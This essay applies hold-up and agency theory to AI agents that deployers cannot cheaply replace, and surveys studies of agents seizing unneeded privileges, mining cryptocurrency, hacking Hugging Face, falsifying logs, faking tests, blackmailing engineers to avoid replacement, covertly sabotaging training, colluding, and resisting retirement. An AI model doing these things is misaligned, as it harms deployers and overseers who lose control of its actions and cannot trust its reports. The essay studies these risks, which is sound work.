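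A deployer can seldom tell from code or notes alone whether an agent is entrenching itself on purpose or through carelessness. Shleifer and Vishny likewise could not easily tell projects that entrench a manager from projects the manager simply favours. But a careless agent will probably document its work equally badly whether or not a successor will read it, whereas an agent that aims to stay will probably document less when it expects to be replaced and find reasons to avoid a standard format that any successor could use.

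### If migration gets cheaper every year

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI will remove most switching costs. Agents can translate data between formats, test integrations, and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. Lock-in that comes only from the labour of moving disappears. In the growth equation, cheaper migration raises *d*. If *g* is 0.3 and the agent takes half of *R*, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 turns growth of 5 percent a month into a decline of 5 percent.

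Better rival models also make the agent less costly to replace. If next year's best rival were worth $10,000 a month more than the customer-service agent, instead of $10,000 less, the gain would cover the $240,000 switching cost within 24 months, and the net cost of replacement would be zero.

This is a strong objection to any forecast of ever-growing dependence, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes an exception for context that a firm cannot export and for partners who refuse to move. The memory experiments suggest that the first exception is real. A better model lost some of its advantage when it worked from a weaker model's record, and it could not recover facts that the earlier notes had left out. Migration is also cheap only if someone knows what to migrate. If only the incumbent can explain how the billing system works, the firm may have to rely on it to plan its own replacement.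 The same tools would also let the incumbent build new integrations faster, which could raise *g* along with *d*.

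## Do present AI agents take more than they were given?

To hold up its deployer, an AI agent must take something its job does not require, and take more when it would cost more to replace. Researchers have tested whether agents take more than they need, and have also come across such behavior by accident. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of replacement cost directly, by varying it and measuring what the agent took. The evidence on present agents comes from studies with other purposes, and most of it concerns agents that their operators could have switched off at any moment.

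### Seven models as system administrators

The SysAdmin tests by Azarm and colleagues are the most direct attempt to count how often AI agents take more than they need. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each administered a Linux computer under four versions of the instructions. A run consisted of ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model did ten runs under each version, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models.

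Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could finish without extra power, but where extra power might help. An AI judge then read the instructions, every command and the agent's stated reasons, and looked for actions that the task did not strictly require. It sorted these into self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. It did not consider whether the agent had completed the task. Two human reviewers checked the judge's work.

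The judge flagged 51 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The corrected rate was zero for Grok 4 Fast, 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 2 percent for each of the other five models. The method can detect blatant cases, since the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gather privileges and resist termination.

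Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate is probably less worrying than it looks. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and it often guessed what they involved and started on them before being asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination. The deployer would pay for the extra work, but the agent had no evident use for it, so it seems more like waste than appropriation.

Claude Opus 4.6's self-preservation was odder. Two versions of the instructions warned the model that it faced termination if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. When its pass rate was 69 percent, Opus said so openly and proposed to repair its earlier failures, a response many employers would welcome from an employee threatened with dismissal.

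The threat of termination is the closest SysAdmin comes to a test of hold-up, because an agent that expects replacement has more to lose by taking things. Each version of the instructions covered 700 tasks. The judge flagged 14 tasks under the plain instructions, 7 with the threat added, 15 with a notice that somebody would review the work for shortcuts, and 15 with both. The drop from 14 to 7 fits the theory, but it is small enough to be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers also added the notice.

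The threat also depended on test results, so an agent could not have made itself safer by taking less. The agents had worked on at most ten tasks, and nobody had invested in anything that depended on them, so anything they took could only have been an agency rent or a mistake.

### What the 1.4 percent leaves out

The reviewers examined every flagged task but only some of the others. They found no unneeded taking in a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks, checked some more, and then assumed that all 2,749 were clean. If the judge had missed unneeded taking in 3 percent of these tasks, a random sample of 51 would still have about a one in five chance of including none of them. The true rate could therefore be two or three times the published one, although the extra checks make this less likely.

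The rate also excludes unneeded use of administrator rights where this is standard practice, because the researchers tuned the judge to ignore it. That is sensible if the aim is to find unusual behaviour, but a deployer measuring how much unneeded access its agent uses would want to count it.

Cheating on tests was a separate category. GPT-5.2 failed for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the script that would have tested the server. GPT-5 mini could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers the test expected. A deployer could easily lose more from this than from an unneeded permission. It resembles the perfunctory work of a supplier who skimps where the customer cannot see, though here too the deployer's dependence was not a factor.

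The largest figures in the study are for refusals to stop. In some runs the researchers sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its task, with a verification code from the original instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40 percent of runs. For the deployer this is a loss of control, though the models said they suspected an impostor. Claude had some reason to, because the researchers could only send it the alert as an ordinary user message. An agent that obeyed any message containing the right code would be easy to hijack.

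Agents were also more likely to take what they didn't need on long tasks. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of the difference. Ten tasks in a row are also a poor guide to the dependence that firms develop on agents over months of work.

Even at a rate of 1.4 percent, an agent that did 10,000 such tasks a month would take something unneeded in about 140 of them. SysAdmin did not put a price on what the agents took, but if each case cost the deployer $5, the loss would be $700 a month. At $100 each, it would be $14,000, a large part of the $20,000 that the firm in the customer-service example would tolerate.

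### Mining cryptocurrency during training

The clearest case of an agent taking resources, outside tests designed to find such behavior, is in *Let It Flow* (2025), which introduced an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the servers on which an Alibaba-affiliated team was training the agent. The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the alerts recurred and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

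The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which diverted computing power from training and raised the team's costs. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary to complete its tasks.

Mining is an unusual use of stolen computing time because it turns that time into money. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy because they can use it to exchange funds. An agent that could keep and spend what it mined would no longer be limited to non-monetary gains.

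It is hard to tell whether ROME had money as a goal, even in the weak sense that hold-up requires. The team described the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Its account omits the amount of computing time involved, and the violations recurred with no clear pattern in time. The case that mining was a goal would be stronger if the agent had mined more whenever more processors were free, or had done something with the proceeds.

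The episode also lacks the main condition for hold-up, because no firm had yet built its work around ROME. The team wrote new training examples to teach the agent to avoid such behaviour, so they had a remedy other than abandoning it. What the agent took unobserved is closer to an agency rent.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises, each supposedly in isolation. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

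Agents given impossible exercises started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another's activity in a shared software store and turned part of the store into a message board. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised it was outside their assignment.

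These agents took many things nobody had given them, including login credentials, administrator rights and the use of another company's rented computing environment. Their goal was a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises, but they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show them how the grading worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

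Like the agent in Pinter's model, the agents in this incident spent resources on a measure of success rather than on the work. But this was not a hold-up, because nobody depended on them. OpenAI could end the runs at any time, and it later deactivated the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion, had invested nothing in them.

The incident is relevant to a deployer who is locked in. Copies of one model may behave alike without coordinating, but these agents did coordinate. They assigned one another work, and some spoiled their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. If a locked-in deployer's agents did the same, threatening to replace one copy with another would be even less useful.

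Unlike the French maintenance workers, however, the agents did not hoard knowledge. When the agent that had started the message board met a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget, it sent its notes so that the newcomer could take over. An agent trying to make itself indispensable would have kept its notes to itself. The agents' behavior seems to have been aimed more at beating the grader than at their own survival.

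Some of the agents also tampered with the records a deployer would use to review their work. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them apparently small trials. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, and the investigators found no sign that they were trying to fool people. But Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

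Anthropic examined narrower incidents from 2026, in which its own models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each involved a single copy of Claude, which pursued only its assigned exercise and did not try to conceal evidence. In some cases, the model tried to stop. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, but the models did not divert anything to another purpose.

### Hard bargaining for somebody else

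Yao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol a hold-up game in which the investor is locked in, because the seller has adapted equipment for a single buyer. They tested a firm option, which the buyer could only take or leave, and a renegotiable one, under which the buyer could pay $15,000 or let the option lapse and make its own offer. In theory the renegotiable option gives the seller no protection, because a selfish buyer will let it lapse and offer next to nothing. In another variant there was no contract, but the instructions mentioned $15,000 as a commonly quoted price.

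| Terms | Human sellers who invested | AI sellers who invested |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 22 of 53 | 0 of 288 |
| No contract, with a reference price | not tested | 0 of 288 |
| Renegotiable option | 43 of 64 | 0 of 288 |
| Firm option | 50 of 55 | 288 of 288 |

The human figures come from Hoppe and Schmitz's laboratory experiment, in which people invested in 67.2 percent of pairs under the renegotiable option. They apparently did so because the contract gave both sides an idea of what they were entitled to, even though it did not bind the buyer. One AI seller explained that the buyer would gain by declining the option whether or not the seller had adapted the equipment, so adapting it would only add to costs.

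The sellers' investment choices stayed the same when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit in a further experiment, which suggests the models were not simply obeying it. To test whether the models were repeating a textbook answer, the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would take up the firm option even for unadapted equipment. Adapting it was then a waste of money, and none of the 48 AI sellers who faced this choice did so. When the models were the investors, they protected themselves by putting money in only when they could name the price, and they chose the most profitable amount in all 768 decisions.

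AI buyers tried to take more when the stakes were higher. When the researchers tripled the cost of adapting the equipment from $8,000 to $24,000, and the adapted equipment's value from $22,000 to $66,000, the buyers still offered at most $1,000. The surplus they tried to keep therefore rose from at least $21,000 to at least $65,000. Hold-up theory predicts this when an investor has more locked in. However, the result does not test the effect of replacement cost as such, because the equipment was always worth nothing to anybody else, so the seller's alternative did not change.

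These buyers were also bargaining for money on their principals' behalf, so the experiment provides no evidence that they would exploit anyone's dependence for their own gain. Similarly, a lawyer's hard bargaining for a client is no evidence that the lawyer would cheat the client on expenses.

### Threats

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models made demands on their own behalf. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known test. A model working for a fictional company read internal emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It could accept replacement or threaten to expose the engineer. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

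Anthropic tested 16 models and stressed that its scenarios deliberately left them few options. In a real company, an agent could argue its case or ask someone else to reconsider. The rates therefore measure what models did when the alternative was failure, not how often an agent at work would threaten anyone.

The blackmail also differs from hold-up in its source of leverage. The engineer's affair had nothing to do with the company's investment in the agent, and the threat would have been just as frightening if the company had ten good substitutes. If the threat worked, it would give the engineer a personal reason not to replace the agent, even if the company could do so cheaply. This is closer to the entrenchment of a manager who makes himself costly to dismiss, although a manager usually does so through the firm's own projects.

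Later training has largely removed this behaviour from Anthropic's models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace it mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which was almost entirely chat and included almost no tool use. They think the model treated the prompt in an unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the blackmail came more from playing a part than from a settled aim of staying in service, so there is less reason to expect it to vary with the deployer's alternatives.

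The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour on three such tests from 22 percent to only 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their ethical dilemmas produced a similar improvement. These conversations looked very different from the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

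Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios much like the test, misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own initiative. A test for blackmail also would not reveal whether an agent kept a permission it no longer needed.

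Open pressure has also occurred outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a widely used programming library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Nothing in the account suggests that the volunteer depended on the agent, so this too was coercion without hold-up.

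### A technical lead that nobody appointed

The scenario that most resembles a deployer's dependence on its agent comes from Lynch and colleagues' experiments. A model played the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. In the scenario, it had worked on the project for two months, kept the full project history, and become the team's "de facto technical lead through competence, not formal appointment". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the model had a good deal of real authority but no formal authority.

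The team planned a training run that would remove some of another model's internal representations, including those the model used to report on itself. The agent objected, but the project lead overruled it. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training would go ahead without removing anything, then told the team that it had finished successfully. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked detailed questions about the files used.

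Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so covertly in 11 of those. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 made a covert change, in one run out of 20. Many of the others blocked or altered the work but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 did in 2.

Here the agent took discretion over what the team's experiment would do, without asking for any change in its own terms. The project lead could have cancelled the experiment or removed the agent, but in the covert cases she had no reason to. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce striking failures, so the rates don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, though it covertly sabotaged the work at almost as high a rate in the other eight.

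In all 240 runs, the agent had the same two months of history and the same standing in the team, so we cannot tell whether this position made it bolder. The models might have done the same on their first day, since their stated objection was to the experiment itself. If so, the behavior would come from the agent's strong opinions, and the deployer's dependence on the agent would only make the problem harder to end.

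### When researchers replace the agent

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of replacement. The experimenters let pairs of AI agents learn to break a rule together for a reward, then replaced one agent with another that had no history of collusion. When the reward continued and the replacement was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. It returned more often than it arose between two new agents from the same models. When the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended the collusion, but the remaining agent kept breaking the rule alone.

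The experimenters varied which agent was replaced, and by which model, but not how much the replacement cost. Their results therefore do not show whether agents collude more when they cost more to replace. They do suggest that a deployer can underestimate its replacement cost by considering the cost of replacing one agent at a time. Suppose two agents that work together divert $15,000 a month, and replacing either would cost the equivalent of $10,000 a month. Replacing one looks worthwhile, but if the remaining agent soon gets the new one to collude, the firm must replace both to stop the diversion. That would cost $20,000 a month, so the firm would do better to tolerate the loss.

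## Do people hand over control without being asked?

People may give an agent more control even if it does nothing to get it. Those who work with an agent for months often stop checking each step, and customers may object when a company tries to retire a popular model.

### What users of Claude Code stop checking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each action or run with full automatic approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

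Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". New users approve actions beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that users are still watching, but about a third of them supplied missing context or corrections, which is closer to helping the agent than to policing it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

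Some of the increase may come from which users stay. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let an agent run from the start. Following the same users over time would show how many changed their habits.

People also seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. When customers' own agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks. Claude made these estimates, and it sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

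### Three rejections in a hundred

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a less favorable picture of the checks that remain. Users rejected only 3 percent of permission requests, but 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. About half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

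Most requests probably concerned harmless commands, so a 3 percent rejection rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with than a command does. To test people's attention directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

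The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But low stakes alone would not explain why they caught fewer commands as the session went on.

Giving up checks like these can be good for the deployer. Suppose a developer earning $90 an hour answers 100 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each, which costs the firm $25 a day. If one request in 10,000 would cause $5,000 of damage, the expected damage is $50 a day. If the developer's checks prevent 13.6 percent of that, they save the firm $6.80, so the firm gains about $18 a day when the developer stops checking. The agent has more freedom but has not captured a rent, because the deployer has lost nothing.

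If each mistake did $50,000 of damage, the same checks would save $68 a day, and a firm that dropped them would lose that money. The loss would be an appropriated quasi-rent only if the firm tolerated it because the agent was costly to replace, and only if the agent had some use for the freedom.

### Trust, fatigue, design or dependence

One of several possible explanations for the rise in automatic approval is that the agent has become more capable. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has less reason to check a more capable agent, and Anthropic's staff seem to have behaved this way. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

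The experiment with paid testers best supports fatigue as the explanation. People may turn on automatic approval because they are tired of answering requests, whatever they think of the agent.

Product design must also account for some of the change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the original default was to ask before every command and file change. Anyone who preferred something else had to change a setting, which people do at different times. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions by individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate program reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

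These subscribers give up step-by-step approval without deciding to, but they hand it to the reviewing program rather than the agent, which can matter. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch, which a person approving 97 requests in 100 might well have missed.

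Lastly, users may hand over control because they depend on the agent. A user might dislike letting it work unchecked but accept this because they would lose too much by switching to another agent. Neither of Anthropic's publications measures this, because neither records what users would lose by switching. The number of sessions is a poor substitute, since trust, fatigue and dependence can all grow with use. However, the explanations lead to different predictions.

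| Explanation | What should happen to automatic approval |
|---|---|
| Earned trust | It falls after a serious mistake, and is higher for tasks the agent does well |
| Fatigue | It rises with the number of requests, and is just as high with an unfamiliar agent |
| Product design | It jumps when the default changes |
| Dependence | It falls when switching becomes cheaper, even if the agent and its settings stay the same |

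A large employer could test for dependence by giving a random half of its teams a second agent that already worked with all their tools. If those teams then tightened their checks on the first agent, dependence was probably part of the reason they had loosened them. The employer would have to make sure that the teams had not tightened their checks because comparing the two agents showed them that the first was worse than they thought.

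### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also help keep a system in service. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. There was no transition period (Willison, 2025), and thousands of users protested within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August every paying user had it again, with a promise of plenty of notice before any future withdrawal (Willison, 2025).

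OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it understates how popular the model was among people who had access, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

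Some of the protesters had made what economists would call specific investments. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13 percent said the user depended on GPT-4o for work, such as running a creative business built around the model. These people had learned its quirks and developed ways of prompting it that did not carry over to GPT-5. About 27 percent of the posts expressed emotional attachment.

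*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28 percent cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. This study and Lai's both use posts by people who joined the protest (only 381 accounts in Lai's), so they cannot show how common such dependence was among users in general.

OpenAI was both the vendor and the deployer here, so its cost of replacing GPT-4o included revenue from subscribers who might leave. If 100,000 people would cancel a $20 monthly subscription, withdrawing the model would cost $2 million a month in revenue, and it would be worth spending $1 million a month to keep it running. If only 5,000 would leave, retiring it would be better. Maurice Saatchi's agency similarly lost clients when he left.

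The events of February 2026 fit this account fairly well. Wu finds that protest posts peaked around the final retirement of GPT-4o, but OpenAI went ahead. It had by then released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with warmer personalities and more ways to adjust them, partly in response to complaints about GPT-5. The concession therefore ended once the substitutes had improved, even though the protest had grown. Dependence may not be the whole explanation, since OpenAI gave two weeks' notice this time and had also become concerned about users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o.

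GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT for about six more months, but by late September 2025 OpenAI's software could move a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The users got the model they wanted, and OpenAI kept their subscriptions. The model itself gained something only if it had a goal that longer service would advance, and the history of the protest provides no evidence of one.

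### Did GPT-4o's own conduct save it?

In one sense people have handed over control without being asked, because they protested over a model whose way of talking they had come to like. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

Such a model need not be trying to stay in service. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed excessive training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had found the new version slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after users rated it well in trials. That version was gone months before the August protest, so it can't be what people wanted back. But the episode shows how a company could select models that users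 will defend, without anyone planning it. Of the three ways an agent might gain without reopening any terms, selection fits GPT-4o best.

Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which describes characters that emerged in long conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, and convinced users to promote them. Users posted prompts designed to call up similar characters, saved files for recreating their own on other models, and campaigned for AI rights. Lopez compares this to biological parasitism, which does not require intent.

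Lopez searched for accounts that showed this pattern, and most of the activity came before August, so the accounts cannot show how much of the protest began this way. A model that agrees with its users would also help an upset user write a petition to save it, which could look like self-preservation.

OpenAI could examine this by comparing how GPT-4o and other models responded when users mentioned GPT-4o's retirement. If GPT-4o had encouraged protest even among users who were looking forward to GPT-5, a goal of staying in service would explain its behaviour better than a habit of pleasing people. If it had supported both those users and the ones who opposed its retirement, the habit would be enough to explain its behaviour.

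### What Anthropic promised its retired models

Anthropic has made a concession partly because of how its models behaved. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. One reason it gave was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It also cited users who valued particular models, the needs of researchers, and the possibility that models have welfare.

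The company has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users and, on request, to developers. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic suggested a blog. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* promises at least three months of weekly essays, which staff review but do not edit. The company did not commit to doing the same for other models.

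Anthropic gave Opus 3 something it had requested, but this was hardly a hold-up. Anthropic already had more capable models and had retired Opus 3 before granting the request, so the model had nothing to withhold. Its popularity with users and researchers influenced the choice, as GPT-4o's popularity had influenced OpenAI, but Anthropic also cited concern for the model's own interests. A deployer can make such a concession even when replacing the model would cost it almost nothing.

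Storing weights is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models in service grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it has conceded little on keeping them in service. *Model deprecations* lists the retirement of Opus 4 in June 2026, Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in November, with Opus 4.5 due to follow in January 2027. Customers get at least 60 days' notice.

The models' apparent interest in staying may be weakening too. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), written for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models were often strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. If a model really had lost interest in staying, it would have one less motive to entrench itself and hold up its deployer. But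 a model that had only learned not to express the aversion might still act on it, and the deployer could not easily detect the difference by interviewing it.

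## What limits how much an AI agent can take?

The cost of replacing an AI agent limits how much a deployer will knowingly let it take. In the customer-service example, that limit was $20,000 a month. An agent might take much less, or take more when nobody is monitoring it. Economists have long studied what agents gain at their principals' expense, but economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether those findings are reassuring.

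### How large are agency rents?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems become extremely good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, while people gradually lose influence over where society is heading. Some systems would also come to seek influence themselves. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that this was a story about agents failing their principals, and that the large literature on such failures did not support it.

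Hanson expects agency rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent that produces $100,000 gains $5,000 at its principal's expense, one that produces $200,000 should gain about $10,000, and the principal is still much better off with the second. He took Christiano to mean that rents would grow so much faster than the value of the work that people would end up worse off than before. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, but find only modest rents. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing someone to manage the kingdom would do worse with a more capable adviser.

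Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle and protector took his throne in 1483. Adult rulers have lost their thrones to advisers too, so his case doesn't show that a gap in ability was to blame, but it does suggest that a principal needs some way to enforce its arrangement with an agent. Carlier and Davidson discuss a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, that most principal-agent models assume enforceable contracts. They answer that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI agents, they would promptly notice and stop using them. But a deployer that is locked in might notice and carry on anyway, because stopping would cost it more.

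Their main reply to Hanson is that Christiano's scenario needs only ordinary rents. Christiano told them the problem was that rents would make AI systems collectively better off. People could also grow richer, as Americans do when China grows, but would have a smaller share of influence over the future. People would become poorer in absolute terms only if they came into conflict with the AI systems.

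Carlier and Davidson also doubt that existing models can determine how much an AI agent could take. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the unpleasant surprises that worry many AI researchers. And rents are a narrow measure of harm. If an agent spends her earnings on a gun and shoots her principal, her agency rent includes what she gained by shirking but not the harm done by the murder.

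How much an AI agent could accumulate in rents depends on what it takes. Carlier and Davidson note that a system whose owner switches it off after each use may be unable to carry wealth forward. Computing time is gone once the agent has used it, but a permission lasts until somebody withdraws it. An agent without money would therefore build up influence mainly through access and autonomy.

### When the rent comes from a sunk investment

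Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents is less reassuring when the principal is locked in. Theories of hold-up usually assume rational parties too, and in some of their examples the taker gets nearly all of the quasi-rent. The peach pickers didn't need to be smarter than the farmer, or to know anything the farmer didn't, to demand $345,000 of a $350,000 quasi-rent.

A principal can sometimes recover an agency rent by paying the agent less. Suppose a warehouse owner cannot watch the night guard, so he pays the guard a $600 bonus for every month without a theft. The bonus keeps the guard awake, and after allowing for the effort, he is $400 a month better off than in any other job. The owner could cut the guard's basic pay by $400, and the bonus would still keep him awake. *Providing Certainty* (2026) notes that in standard models of this kind, an agent gets no rent unless something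 limits how far the principal can cut the pay. The paper's own model is an exception, because a lower payment can also weaken the agent's incentive. An AI agent draws no pay, so its deployer cannot recover a rent this way.

A supplier that expects to exploit a locked-in customer may offer a discount to win the contract, which compensates the customer in advance for some of the cost of hold-up. An AI agent has no money for a discount, although it might do unusually careful work while the deployer is still choosing an agent.

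Inspection also works better against agency rents. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies customers who buy AI-generated work without knowing which model the supplier used. The supplier's gain fell steadily as the customer's set of tests grew. But inspection could raise the supplier's gain, because some customers would pay for the most expensive model, GPT-4o, only if they could check that the supplier had used it.

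If an inspection revealed that the customer-service agent was taking $35,000 a month, the firm could credibly threaten to replace it, and an agent that responded to threats would cut back to just under $20,000. Even perfect inspection would not reduce the amount further, because the firm would lose $20,000 a month by replacing the agent.

### Do copies compete with one another?

Carlier and Davidson quote an argument that a principal could hold an auction among otherwise identical agents and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. Copying an AI agent would be a cheap way to add bidders, since the copies, unlike human workers, don't each have to be taught. But an auction among only those copies would give the principal no real choice, because they would all have the same incentive problem.

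Suppose the firm replaced its customer-service agent with a copy that could use the same integrations and notes. The change would cost almost nothing. But if the copy had the same goals, it would take as much as the original, and the firm would be no better off. The $20,000 limit assumed that the best alternative would take nothing. More generally,

most an agent can visibly take = replacement cost + what its replacement would take

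The firm's present agent is worth $100,000 a month before it takes anything, and the best rival would be worth $80,000 after switching costs. If the rival then took $7,000, the firm would be left with $73,000, so it would tolerate its present agent taking up to $27,000. Only an agent that would take less than the present one can lower this limit. Switching to a copy costs nothing, but the copy takes whatever the original takes, so the firm never has a reason to switch to it.

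AI agents may differ in how much they take. Some models in the SysAdmin tests took things they didn't need more often than others, although much of the difference was probably waste. Models from different developers could still share some habits if their developers trained them similarly.

Copies might compete if each wanted only to keep itself running. The threat of replacement, even by an identical copy, would then restrain the incumbent, because it would lose the only thing it wanted. But an agent that wants a certain result, and doesn't mind which copy achieves it, loses nothing when another copy takes over. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, which helped one another to their own detriment, behaved more like agents with a shared goal than like rivals.

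A fresh copy lacks its predecessor's history, which could help if the taking arose from something the original had read or learned on the job rather than from its training. But the firm would have to start the copy without the original's notes, which could make its work worse and so make replacement costly again.

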